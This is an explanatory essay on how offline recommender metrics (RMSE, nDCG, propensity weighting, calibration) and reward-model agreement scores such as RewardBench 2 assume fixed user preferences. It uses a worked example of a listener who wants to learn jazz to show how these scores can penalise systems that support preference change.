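# Evaluation metrics that assume fixed preferences, and whether they reward systems for keeping users the same

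## The metrics, and what it means to assume fixed preferences

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as songs, films or products, to show each user. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Before releasing a new version of either, developers compare candidates, mostly using data that people have already produced. This data consists of clicks, plays and ratings for recommender systems, and judgements between pairs of answers for reward models. A candidate scores well if it agrees with what people preferred when the data was collected. But preferences change, sometimes because of the system itself, so these scores may favour systems that keep their users the same.

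Suppose Ruth subscribes to a music streaming service. Nearly everything in her listening history is rock, but she has said on a settings page that she wants to learn to like jazz. The service's developers have two candidate systems. One would keep recommending rock, and the other would mix in some jazz, starting with records close to the rock she knows. Which would score higher on a standard test?

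### Scores for recommender systems

The test starts from the service's log. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) defines a log entry as any recorded event that links a user to an item, such as a rating, a click or a purchase. An entry may also include the time of the event and other details. If the log is laid out as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, most cells are empty. Ruth's remark about jazz doesn't link her to a particular item, so it can't be entered in the table.

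In held-out prediction, the tester hides part of the record of what users did, trains the candidate system on the rest, and checks how well the system predicts the hidden part. Some testers hide entries at random, and others hide the latest ones. Both methods are offline evaluation, which means scoring a system on stored data without showing its output to anyone. The stored data are usually logged data, a record of what users saw and did while an earlier system was running.

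Three scores come up again and again. The oldest suits ratings. Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the predicted ratings lie from the hidden ones:

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted rating − hidden rating)² )

A lower RMSE is better. A system that is one star off on each of four hidden ratings has an RMSE of 1. A system that gets three of them exactly right and misses the fourth by two stars also has an RMSE of 1, because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

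As *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) recounts, the field began with rating prediction and has since moved to scores for ranked lists. The simplest is the hit rate at k: the share of users for whom at least one of the top k recommendations is among the hidden items. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes account of where in the list the hits fall. In the common version, which Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, set out, the formulas for one user are:

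DCG@k = Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

Here rel(i) is 1 if the item in position i is one of the hidden items and 0 otherwise, and IDCG is the highest DCG any list could have for that user. The tester then averages the nDCG over users. Suppose the tester hid two items, the system recommends three, and the hidden ones appear in positions 1 and 3. The DCG is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible list would have put them in positions 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the nDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92. If the hidden items were in positions 2 and 3 instead, the nDCG would drop to 0.69, but the hit rate would still be 1.

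Readers need to know how a published nDCG was computed, because software libraries can give different values for the same predictions. Tamm and colleagues ran one set of predictions through ten libraries. Seven gave an nDCG of 0.093, and one that left out the normalising step gave 0.463. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023) also prove, in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, that nDCG averaged over many users can put two systems in the opposite order from DCG, because dividing by each user's best possible score changes how much that user counts.

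The zero in rel(i) matters most for Ruth. Shani and Gunawardana point out in *Evaluating Recommendation Systems* that the offline tester has to assume a user would have ignored every unused item even if the system had recommended it. This may be false, since the user may never have heard of the item. If the hidden part of Ruth's log is nearly all rock, a jazz track scores nothing and takes a position where a rock track might have scored. This can happen even if her taste hasn't changed, because she might have enjoyed the jazz track from the start and the log would still have no entry for it. We therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the cause is a gap in the log or a change in the user.

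### Scores for reward models

Reward models come from pairwise comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers label that answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and train the model to give each answer a number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual link between those numbers and people's choices, a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

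P(A preferred to B, given x) = exp(r(x, A)) / ( exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison; equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

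The agreement score is the share of recorded human comparisons in which the reward model gives a higher score to the answer the person preferred. A model that does this in 150 of 200 pairs scores 75%. Guessing would score about 50% with pairs, or 25% on tests with four answers to choose from, which make up most of RewardBench 2.

In this standard form, r depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it has no term for who made the judgement or when. Suppose that in March Ruth asks a chat assistant about a famous jazz record, and prefers an answer that agrees the music is shapeless to one that explains how to follow the theme. By September she would choose the explanation. The March comparison is still in the data, and a reward model that favours the explanation loses a point on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumption that preferences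 are static among the limits of aligning a system with "human rewards", along with the assumptions that they are complete and independent of context.

### Three versions of the assumption

The fixed-preference assumption treats what a user preferred at the time of data collection as what the user prefers, or should get, at any later time. That wording covers three separate claims:

- No change: the user's preferences stay the same after the data come in.
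- No influence: the system under evaluation does not itself change them.
- Right standard: the preference in the record is what a good system ought to serve.

A test can drop one of these and keep the others, so it is worth asking about each in turn.

A random split relies most heavily on the no-change claim because it mixes early and late behaviour. Shani and Gunawardana note that a tester who ignores time in this way assumes that the timing of a user's choices is unimportant. A split by date relies on the claim less. If Ruth took up jazz in the last month of the log, the hidden part contains jazz, and a system that predicted the change scores higher. But the tester still expects people who use the new system to behave much as they did in the log.

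Splitting the data by date does not remove the system's influence. Ruth's last month still shows what she did while the old system was choosing her music. Jeunen and colleagues state the no-influence assumption formally. They ask when DCG gives an unbiased estimate of what a live experiment would measure, and their first condition is that the response to an item in one session does not depend on the rankings shown in other sessions. For Ruth, this means that hearing a jazz record on Monday has no effect on whether she enjoys another one on Friday. Under that condition, no system could teach her to like jazz over a series of sessions, and the score cannot credit one that did. Jeunen and colleagues call their assumptions flawed but useful as a starting point. They say that dropping this one would require methods from reinforcement learning, which model how present actions alter later states,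 and would lose DCG's simple form.

The right-standard claim is about value, and it can fail even where the other two hold. Ruth's log may accurately show what she enjoys, now and next year, and she may still want something else from the service. Shani and Gunawardana call it a basic assumption of the field that users will prefer the system with the more accurate predictions. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, give a commercial counterexample. A shop gains little from correctly predicting a purchase that the customer would have made anyway, and the recommendation may displace one that would have led to a further sale. If the developers instead try both systems on real subscribers and count plays, they no longer rely on the no-influence claim, because the systems can influence people during the experiment, but they still assume that plays are the right standard.

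### Kinds of change

Whether a score should reward a change in the user depends on what caused the change and what the user thinks of it. Drift is change that would have happened without the system, as when Ruth moves in with a jazz drummer and picks up the taste at home. Induced change is change that the system causes, as when a music service slips a jazz track into every playlist and Ruth likes jazz after some months. Endorsed change is change that the user approves of on informed reflection, as when Ruth learns how the service changed her taste and is glad that it did. Induced change isn't always endorsed, since the same playlists could have left her with a taste for something she would rather not listen to. A system can also cause entrenchment, which means making present preferences last longer than they otherwise would have. For example, Ruth was tiring of rock, but the service played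 her little else and she stayed with it.

Tracking a change in a user's preferences also needs to be distinguished from supporting one. Tracking is noticing that a user has changed, as when Ruth plays jazz for a month and her recommendations follow. Supporting is helping a user make a change she wants, as when Ruth wants to get into jazz but has not yet played any, and the service suggests where to start. A system can be good at tracking and useless at supporting, because tracking relies on new behaviour. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, argue that the standard accuracy metrics do not account for changing preferences. They propose measuring a "barrier-to-exit", the effort a user must make before the system recognises that her preferences have changed. This measures tracking, so it would not register Ruth's wish before she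 had acted on it.

Two records of a user's preferences can differ even when the preferences haven't changed. Rakova and Chowdhury cite several studies in which users rated the same item differently on different occasions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down, and Slovic later described preferences as partly constructed when people are asked about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people build their preferences out of reasons and values. If this is right, a rating or a comparison partly reflects how and when someone asked for it. An evaluator who sees Ruth's answers change should therefore rule out ordinary inconsistency before concluding that her preferences changed, and in some cases she may not have had a settled preference to begin with.

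### Why offline tests remain in use

Developers also test on live users, but late and sparingly. Jeunen and colleagues point out that engineers must bring each candidate system up to production standard, wait days or weeks for a clear result, and accept that a poor candidate may harm the experience of the people who get it. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) adds that detecting a small effect can take millions of users. An offline test takes less time and engineering work, exposes no one to a bad system, and lets other researchers repeat it on the same data.

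Most academic researchers have no live service to experiment on. Of the 117 papers on recommender systems that Jannach and Bauer examined from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. Offline experiments remain common. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on systems that match their recommendations to the mix of a user's past interests, and reports that 88% of the studies were offline, 8% involved user studies, and one paper ran an experiment on a live service.

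There is also evidence that offline scores are informative. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that offline metrics correlated with performance when the systems interacted with simulated users. Jeunen and colleagues used a week of data from an experiment with over 40 million users on a short-video platform. In the main feed, their version of DCG had correlations above 0.9 with daily live results for explicit responses such as likes, but as low as 0.17 for passive signals such as watching a video to the end. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared the usual sparse tests with tests on much fuller records of what users liked. Their agreement depended on the dataset, and no single design was best everywhere.

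These results support Shani and Gunawardana's recommendation to weed out poor candidates offline before testing the few that remain in user studies or live experiments. But if the offline test ranks the jazz system low enough, the developers will never try it on Ruth.

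## Checking a held-out recommendation score for a penalty on change

In held-out prediction, developers collect a log, clean it, split it, train each candidate, have it rank the items, and score the ranking, in that order. A penalty on change can enter at any of these steps, and fixing one step doesn't remove a penalty introduced at another. For example, if Ruth's streaming service replaces nDCG with a better score, the log will still lack the jazz that the old system never offered her.

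### Collecting and cleaning the log

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, distinguish two ways to use a log. In interaction prediction, the tester looks only at how users responded to recommendations. If the old system offered Ruth almost no jazz, the log holds almost nothing about her response to it. In behaviour prediction, the tester also counts what users found for themselves, such as a jazz record that Ruth searched for. Hidasi and Czapp consider behaviour prediction good enough as a rough guide to live performance, but point out that a perfect predictor would recommend items that users would have found without it. Such a predictor would be of little use to Ruth, who wants help with jazz because she doesn't know where to look.

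Data cleaning can also remove or distort early signs of a change in preferences. Mancino and colleagues recorded how 517 papers prepared their interaction data. The most common operations were dropping users with too few entries (28.1% of all recorded operations) and dropping items with too few (25.3%). Binarisation, which turns ratings into plain positive signals, was next at 14.9%. A threshold of five entries per item removes a jazz record that only four subscribers have played, along with Ruth's play of it. If the tester treats every rating as positive, an album she hated counts as a success. About 39% of the papers omitted their preparation steps or described them only indirectly, so readers often can't check for these problems.

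A test meant to detect change also needs reliable dates. MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings, records when people rated a film, not when they watched it. In the version with ten million ratings, Hidasi and Czapp found that 27% of entries shared a timestamp with another entry by the same user. The file is also sorted by item number, so tied ratings appear in the same false viewing order for many users. When Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of a neural network that uses order, its accuracy on this data fell by about a quarter. They attribute this drop to the ties and the sorting rather than to the network following people's changing tastes.

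### Splitting the log

Suppose the log holds 100 of Ruth's plays, 80 of rock and then 20 of jazz after she took it up. The three common splits divide them as follows.

| Split | Training part | Hidden part |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% hidden | about 64 rock, 16 jazz | about 16 rock, 4 jazz |
| Leave-one-out (latest play hidden) | 80 rock, 19 jazz | 1 jazz |
| By date, at the moment of the switch | 80 rock | 20 jazz |

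Under the random split, a system that correctly detects the switch and now recommends only jazz can match about 4 of the 20 hidden plays, while one that keeps recommending rock can match 16, so the system that detected the switch scores lower. Hidasi and Czapp accept such splits only where preferences are long-term and mostly static. They think recommendation doesn't meet this condition because catalogues, interests and promotions keep changing.

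Leave-one-out works better for Ruth. Her hidden play is jazz and the training part already contains 19 jazz plays, so a system that follows recent behaviour should do well. But users' last plays fall on different dates, so a system predicting Ruth's play in March may have trained on what other people played the following November. Sun (2023) shows in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* that even the simplest method, recommending whatever is popular, can then offer a user items that became popular only later. This leak also makes drift easier to cope with than it would be in practice, so a candidate that copes well with drift has less chance to stand out. Hidasi and Czapp found that, on two of three shopping datasets, a step from one item to the next in the hidden part was more likely to appear in the training part under leave-one-out than under a split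 by date.

A split by date draws one boundary across all users and hides what comes after it. The hidden plays can then include changes in taste, but how well a system can respond to them depends on what data it has when it makes each prediction. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. In the "successive" version, the system predicts each hidden play in turn, using all the plays before it, including those after the boundary. Once Ruth has played a few jazz records, the system can adjust its predictions. In the "all" version, the system must predict the whole hidden set from what came before the boundary, so it gets credit for the jazz only if it predicted her change in taste in advance.

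The difference affects how models rank. Gusak and colleagues treat the successive version as the closest to live use and check how well other tests reproduce its ordering of many model configurations on eight datasets. They use Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For nDCG at ten items, leave-one-out averaged 0.71 and the "all" version 0.43. On one MovieLens dataset, the model that came first of four under the successive version came last under "all". Saying "we split by date" therefore doesn't fully describe a test, and a reader who cares about changing users also needs to know whether the system could see those users' most recent behaviour.

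Splitting by date also has drawbacks. When Gusak and colleagues hid the latest tenth of the interactions, only 10% to 44% of users, depending on the dataset, had any interactions in the hidden part. The test leaves out anyone who left before the boundary, so if Ruth cancelled her subscription because the service kept playing her the same records, her departure would not count against the old system. The old system also influenced what the remaining users played, as it does under any split.

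Random and leave-one-out splits have nonetheless been the usual choice. Sun classified 88 papers from the main recommender-systems conference between 2020 and 2022: 30 used random splits, 22 used leave-one-out and 17 used a single boundary in time. Most of the rest used simulations. Gusak and colleagues found leave-one-out in 77.3% of 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on sequential recommenders, which model the order of a user's actions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) also describes it as the most common protocol in earlier work on these systems. In that paper, a simple heuristic beat the trained models on five of six datasets split by date, which suggests that a system can score well on such a split without a sophisticated model of how people's preferences develop.

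A single score from any of these splits can also hide changes in performance over time. Scheidt and Beel (2021), in *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, ran six algorithms on ten datasets, all versions of four well-known collections. They moved forward a month or a year at a time, retrained each algorithm on everything up to that point, and tested it on the last 20% of each user's ratings. Performance changed over time on 90% of the datasets, and the ranking of the algorithms changed on 60%. On Amazon's toy reviews, recommending the most popular items was best at the first step and a nearest-neighbour method was best at the second. The order settled only after ten years.

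This is good evidence that a result can depend on when someone measures it, but weaker evidence that people's tastes drifted. The datasets were growing throughout, most of the reordering happened early, when there was little data, and the larger datasets were more stable. The algorithms also tended to improve or worsen together. Scheidt and Beel leave open which factors caused the changes, but their candidates include the number of users, items, and ratings per user.

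### Training and ranking

A system can follow Ruth's changing preferences only if its training gives her recent behaviour more weight than her old behaviour, or at least includes it. In *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice*, Schnabel, Wan and Yang (2022) reviewed 223 papers that proposed new recommenders and found that very few described how to update the model with little computation as data arrived. They note that services commonly retrain at intervals of days or weeks instead, which can leave recommendations out of date. Sun writes that mainstream models treat two interactions ten years apart as if they happened on the same day.

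Giving a model newer data helps. Gusak and colleagues trained a model without the most recent data, which they had set aside for tuning, and then retrained it with that data included. Its nDCG on a dataset of beauty products rose from 0.022 to 0.040. They attribute this partly to shifts in preference and partly to having more data, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Throwing old data away is riskier. Hidasi and Czapp compared a neural network with a nearest-neighbour method by recall, the share of hidden items that appear among the top recommendations. With five recommendations, the network did 5.7% better when trained on all the data but 29.6% worse when trained on only the last 14 days. A tester who shortens the training window to account for changing tastes may therefore pick a different winner for reasons unrelated to taste. Sun also notes that two people may buy the same phone,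 one on release day and the other just before the shop stops selling it, after choosing among quite different alternatives. Similarly, a difference between Ruth's old and new plays may come from a change in the catalogue.

Ranking introduces a problem that remains even when the model has a perfect estimate of the user's tastes. In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), a Netflix paper with the same title as the 2025 survey mentioned earlier, Harald Steck imagines a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. With no other information, the system's best strategy is to always guess romance, which is right 70% of the time. Guessing each genre in proportion to the user's viewing is right only 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time.

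Even with data on individual films, the most accurate list of recommendations can omit a user's minor interest. Steck estimates from MovieLens data that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. A user who watches 70% romance and 30% action is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action. If the top films of the two genres are equally popular within them, the tenth romance film is still 2.33/2.1 = 1.11 times as likely to be chosen as the top action film, so the most accurate list of ten contains no action. A new interest nearly always begins as a minor one, so it can be left out in the same way.

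### How large the penalty is

We can work out the size of the penalty in a simple case with invented numbers. Each system shows Ruth a list of ten tracks, and the score is the expected number she plays, which is the sum of the hit probabilities for the ten slots. The hit rate defined earlier measures only whether there was at least one hit. On the old log, the probability of a hit is 0.30 for a rock slot and 0.05 for a jazz slot. System A shows ten rock tracks, and system B shows seven rock and three jazz.

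A: 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 expected hits

B: 7 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.05 = 2.25 expected hits

B loses by 0.75, a quarter of A's score. In general, if a system moves m slots from a familiar kind of item to an unfamiliar one, then

penalty = m × (p_familiar − p_unfamiliar)

where each p is the probability of a hit on the data in use. Here that is 3 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.75. The penalty grows with each slot the system gives to the new interest, and it is largest for the people who have furthest to go.

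If the score weights items by position, the penalty depends on where the new items sit in the list. With DCG's weights, B scores about 17% lower than A when the three jazz tracks are in the last three places, and about 39% lower when they are in the first three. A developer who tunes B to this score will push the jazz towards the bottom, where Ruth is less likely to see it.

Suppose the service runs B anyway, and after some weeks the probabilities for Ruth are 0.25 for rock and 0.35 for jazz. If a tester then collects new data from her and scores both lists again, B scores higher.

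| Probabilities used | A's expected hits | B's expected hits |
|---|---|---|
| Old log: rock 0.30, jazz 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| After weeks with B: rock 0.25, jazz 0.35 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The penalty has become a bonus of 0.3, because jazz is now more likely than rock to get a hit. But this comparison tests A on a user whom B has changed. Had Ruth spent those weeks with A, and had her preferences stayed as they were, A would still be getting 3.0. Each system scores higher than the other on the user it produced, but if we test each on its own user, A gets 3.0 and B gets 2.8. B gains 0.3 by including jazz, which is less than the 0.5 lost from a drop of 0.05 in each of ten rock slots. With rock at 0.25, B would need to raise jazz above about 0.42 to get more hits from its changed user than A gets from its unchanged one.

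Fresh data therefore removes part of the penalty, cutting B's deficit from 0.75 to 0.2, and whether it removes the rest depends on how much Ruth comes to enjoy jazz. We can't tell from it whether the change was good. Ruth had asked for help getting to like jazz, so she may well be glad of the change, even with 0.2 fewer hits per list. But if B had given her a taste for gossip podcasts that she wishes she could drop, every number in the table could be the same. A's steady 3.0 could likewise come from a contented rock fan, or from an entrenched one who would have moved on if the service had let her.

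Such a penalty is sometimes justified. If another subscriber has heard plenty of jazz, dislikes it and doesn't want to change, the 0.75 correctly reflects three wasted slots. The calculation penalises B in both cases because it uses only the current probability of a hit, which may be the same for Ruth and this subscriber.

### Predicting the next item

Research on sequential recommenders mostly uses a form of held-out prediction in which the target is whatever the user did next. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, call this next-item prediction. Given a user's past interactions, the system should rank the next one near the top. Their paper is about systems that use reinforcement learning to plan for the total effect of a long series of recommendations. Of 24 papers that evaluated such systems offline, 22 used next-item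 prediction, although one would expect these systems to need a different test.

Deffayet and colleagues argue that the test is short-sighted because it scores one prediction at a time on a record that the new system had no part in shaping, so it relies on the no-influence claim. They cite a study in which systems that accounted only for the next response did at least as well on this test as systems that planned ahead. They also argue that adding delayed measures, such as how long a user stayed with an item, wouldn't be enough, since the tester would still score each recommendation separately and miss the effect of the series.

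They also object to using the user's next choice as the target, because that choice depended on what the old system showed, and users themselves may be short-sighted or wary of anything new. A candidate scores best by reproducing those choices, even when another recommendation would have pleased the user more. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) make a similar complaint in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*. They argue that predicting the next click ties a system to users' past paths and to whatever shaped them, when it should help people find what they need more easily than before. They say the field still commonly treats behaviour as truth and preference as stable, fifteen years after similar criticisms first appeared.

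The remaining objection, which should also worry supporters of system B, is that next-item prediction checks only how high the system ranked one recorded item. A live service shows users the top-ranked items, and the log may have no information about those. A model that ranks thousands of items will tend to put some at the top because it has overestimated their value. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the model uses its estimates for later steps to revise those for earlier ones, so errors can spread. B might put a difficult free-jazz record at the top of Ruth's list because it overestimates the record's long-term value, while still ranking her next rock track high enough for a respectable score. The test can therefore undervalue a system that would help Ruth explore, and it can also fail to detect one that would put her off jazz permanently.

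### Correcting for what the old system showed

If the log contains little jazz because the old system offered little, a natural remedy is to give the rare jazz entries more weight. Inverse propensity weighting does this. The propensity is the probability with which the old system showed an item, and the tester estimates the new system's average response as

(1/n) × Σ (new system's probability of showing the item / old system's probability) × response

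summed over the n items that the old system showed.

In Ruth's invented example, the old system filled 1,000 slots at random, 90% with rock and 10% with jazz. She played 270 of the 900 rock tracks and 5 of the 100 jazz tracks. The raw record has 54 rock plays for every jazz play, although she was only six times as likely to play a rock track as a jazz track when the system offered one. System B would show 70% rock and 30% jazz, so each rock play gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and each jazz play a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The estimate for System B is (270 × 0.78 + 5 × 3)/1,000 ≈ 0.225 hits per slot, or 2.25 for a list of ten.

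This is exactly what B would score if Ruth's taste hadn't changed. The weighting has corrected the distortion caused by what the old system offered. It hasn't moved the estimate towards the 2.8 that B gets after some weeks, because every response in the calculation dates from before Ruth had heard much jazz. Multiplying her five jazz plays by three correctly estimates how she would respond to three times as many jazz tracks only if hearing them doesn't change her taste.

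In principle, a tester can weight whole series of recommendations instead of single ones. If the old system had, by chance, given some users long runs of jazz, their later responses would show the effect of those runs, and the tester could give those users more weight. Deffayet and colleagues accept that this kind of evaluation avoids all three of their objections in theory. In practice, the weights multiply with each recommendation. Ten successive weights of 3 multiply to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the estimate can depend on a few users. Weighting also can't make up for missing data on items the old system never showed. Said and colleagues regard this gap as the central problem, since the most valuable recommendation may be one that the user never had the chance to accept.

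Some researchers have tried to relax the assumption that responses stay the same, using methods suited to responses that drift over time. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes earlier methods that weight past observations differently or model the changes as a time series. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) reports that, on several recommendation problems, its method gives better estimates than one that uses only a sliding window of recent data. It also notes that changing conditions have been studied far less than stable ones.

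Induced change is harder, because each candidate would produce a different future. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) addresses both kinds of change, which it calls passive and active non-stationarity, and describes its method as a first step for active change. The method requires the changes to have some regular structure. If they are arbitrary, past data may not help predict how a new system will perform, even where drift is the only change. Ruth's service would therefore need to know a good deal about how exposure to jazz affects people before it could tell from a log what B would do to her.

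### Matching the mix of a user's interests

Another response is to keep the hit count and add a second score. This is still uncommon. Said and colleagues cite a review of research on recommender evaluation in which 32% of papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. Steck proposed one such score, calibration, to protect people's lesser interests. He warned that lists filled with a user's main interest might gradually narrow what that person likes. Only field data on listening and viewing can show whether this happens.

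A list is calibrated if its mix of genres matches the mix in the user's history. Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two distributions:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g) × log( p(g) / q(g) ), summed over genres g

p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's history, and q(g) is its share in the recommended list. The result is 0 when the two match and grows as they differ more. The formula fails if a genre is missing from the list, so Steck mixes 1% of p into q before calculating. For the viewer with 70% romance and 30% action, a list of seven romance and three action films scores 0, an even split scores 0.08, and a list with no action scores 1.13. Unlike the hit count, the measure rises sharply when a minor interest disappears from the list.

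*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) argues that an accurate system should choose such a mix anyway. It attributes the one-genre list to counting every hit, when a person may have time for only one film. Suppose our viewer wants romance tonight with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3, and will watch the best film on the list in the genre they want. In the paper's example, each film's value follows an exponential distribution, so the expected value of the best of m films is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The m-th romance film therefore adds expected value proportional to 0.7/m, and the m-th action film adds value proportional to 0.3/m. Choosing the ten films that add the most gives seven romance films and three action films.

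Calibration also assumes fixed preferences, though, because it measures recommendations against the user's history. It protects a lesser interest in proportion to its share of that history, even when the user's interests are changing. Ruth's 275 plays in the example above were 98% rock. Measured against those plays, system A's all-rock list has a mismatch of 0.07, and system B's list, with three jazz tracks, has a mismatch of 0.28. A developer who added calibration to help B would find that B scored worse than A on both measures.

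*Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin et al., 2024) describes a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then moved to historical novels, and for the last two years has mostly read science fiction. A list that reflects all ten years would count as well calibrated but might strike her as out of date. Steck's formula lets the tester address this by giving recent items more weight when calculating p. Most studies in the 2025 survey follow Steck's measure, but one predicts the user's future mix from how the past mix has changed. Both changes help with tracking because they bring the target closer to what the user does now.

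They don't help Ruth before she has played any jazz. Steck says plainly that calibration as first defined won't take users into genres outside their past, and offers an extension that does:

target = β × p₀(g) + (1 − β) × p(g)

where p₀ is a mix that gives every genre some share, such as the average over all users, and β sets how much of it to include. The 2025 survey also describes a study that blends in a target chosen by experts. Once the target no longer has to come from the user's history, it could equally come from what she has said she wants. Someone then has to decide what the target should be, a choice that the ordinary hit count makes silently in favour of the past.

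### How well offline scores predict later results

The main evidence that offline scores are a fair guide to how systems perform in use comes from simulations by Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* If these penalties were always large, the scores should be poor guides. In each of six simulated environments, they scored the recommenders on an initial set of ratings, then let each one recommend items over many rounds, retraining as ratings came in. The correlation mentioned in the previous section is between those initial scores and the average ratings that users gave later. Beyond a certain point, however, further gains in nDCG brought little improvement in ratings, so a service choosing between two accurate systems would lose little by deciding on other grounds.

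Two features of the experiments limit how far this answers the worry about Ruth. Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random from all pairs of users and items, so their data had none of the gaps found in a real system's log. Also, recommendations changed what users liked in only one of the six environments. In that environment, each time a user received an item on some topic, her liking for that topic rose by a fixed amount and her liking for the others fell slightly. Too much of one topic in a short time also bored her and lowered her ratings. The correlation held in this environment too, but with a striking exception.

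A recommender that offered everyone the items with the highest average ratings had almost the same offline nDCG as one that guessed at random. It also did no better than the random recommender in the environment with fixed preferences. Where preferences could change, its ratings rose well above the random recommender's. It had pushed users towards certain topics, and by the end the average liking for two of them had risen from roughly 3 to above 4.5 on a five-point scale. The offline score did not reflect this. Another recommender did worse under the same rules of change than it did with fixed preferences.

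These simulations measured success by the user's current rating, which a recommender could raise either by finding items she already liked or by changing what she liked. The popularity recommender got credit for changing what users liked. The simulations didn't model whether users would have approved of such changes, so a high correlation shows that offline scores predict later ratings, but not whether users would welcome how the system raised them.

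Evidence from live services is less encouraging about the standard tests. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, ran five versions of a recommender on each of five commercial services, four retailers and a video service. When they predicted each item from all of a user's other items, including later ones, the version with the best offline recall also got the most clicks only 12.86% of the time, below the 20% expected from picking at random. When they used only earlier items and gave less credit for popular ones, the figure rose to 34.29%. Respecting the order of events did bring the offline choice closer to the live one, but 34.29% was the best result from many settings, on only five services, so the exact figure may not carry over.

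Their live trial ran for 18 days and measured whether a user interacted with a recommended item within ten minutes. A trial that short might end before Ruth came to prefer jazz, while B was still getting 2.25 hits to A's 3.0.

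## Checking a reward model's agreement score

Some of the labels used to compute an agreement score stay correct however the user changes. If Ruth asks her chat assistant how many beats are in a bar of 5/4, the answer is five both before and after she takes up jazz. But if she asks which of two records to buy, the better answer may depend on what she likes at the time. To judge a reported score, we need to know which kind of label it uses, who supplied the labels, and when.

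### What RewardBench 2 tests

RewardBench 2 is a public test for reward models, released in 2025. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chat assistants. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues used a different method in each of six domains to decide which answers were right.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis for the label |
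|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged accuracy separately and had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics on when to refuse, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers came from deliberately altered prompts |
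| Ties | 102 | Hand-made questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

A reward model gets an item right if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. In the Ties domain, it must score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts together count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

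Hardly any of these labels record what a particular person preferred. Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness partly because labels based on preference would turn subjective judgements into targets. Fixed labels therefore do no harm in maths or instruction following. They do little harm in Factuality, where an answer can go out of date, but not because a user's taste has changed. Fixing the Safety labels is riskier, since they depend on a view about which requests an assistant should refuse, and people may revise that view. Malik and colleagues tried to be cautious where users might disagree.

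A high score on this test is much weaker evidence about matters of taste. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) took 10,794 comparisons on creative and everyday topics from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. A reward model that scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 scored only 68.7% on their test questions. About 21% of the votes were ties, and two annotators who reviewed 50 of the comparisons found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Visitors also had opposite reasons for their votes, with some choosing an answer because it was detailed and others because it was short.

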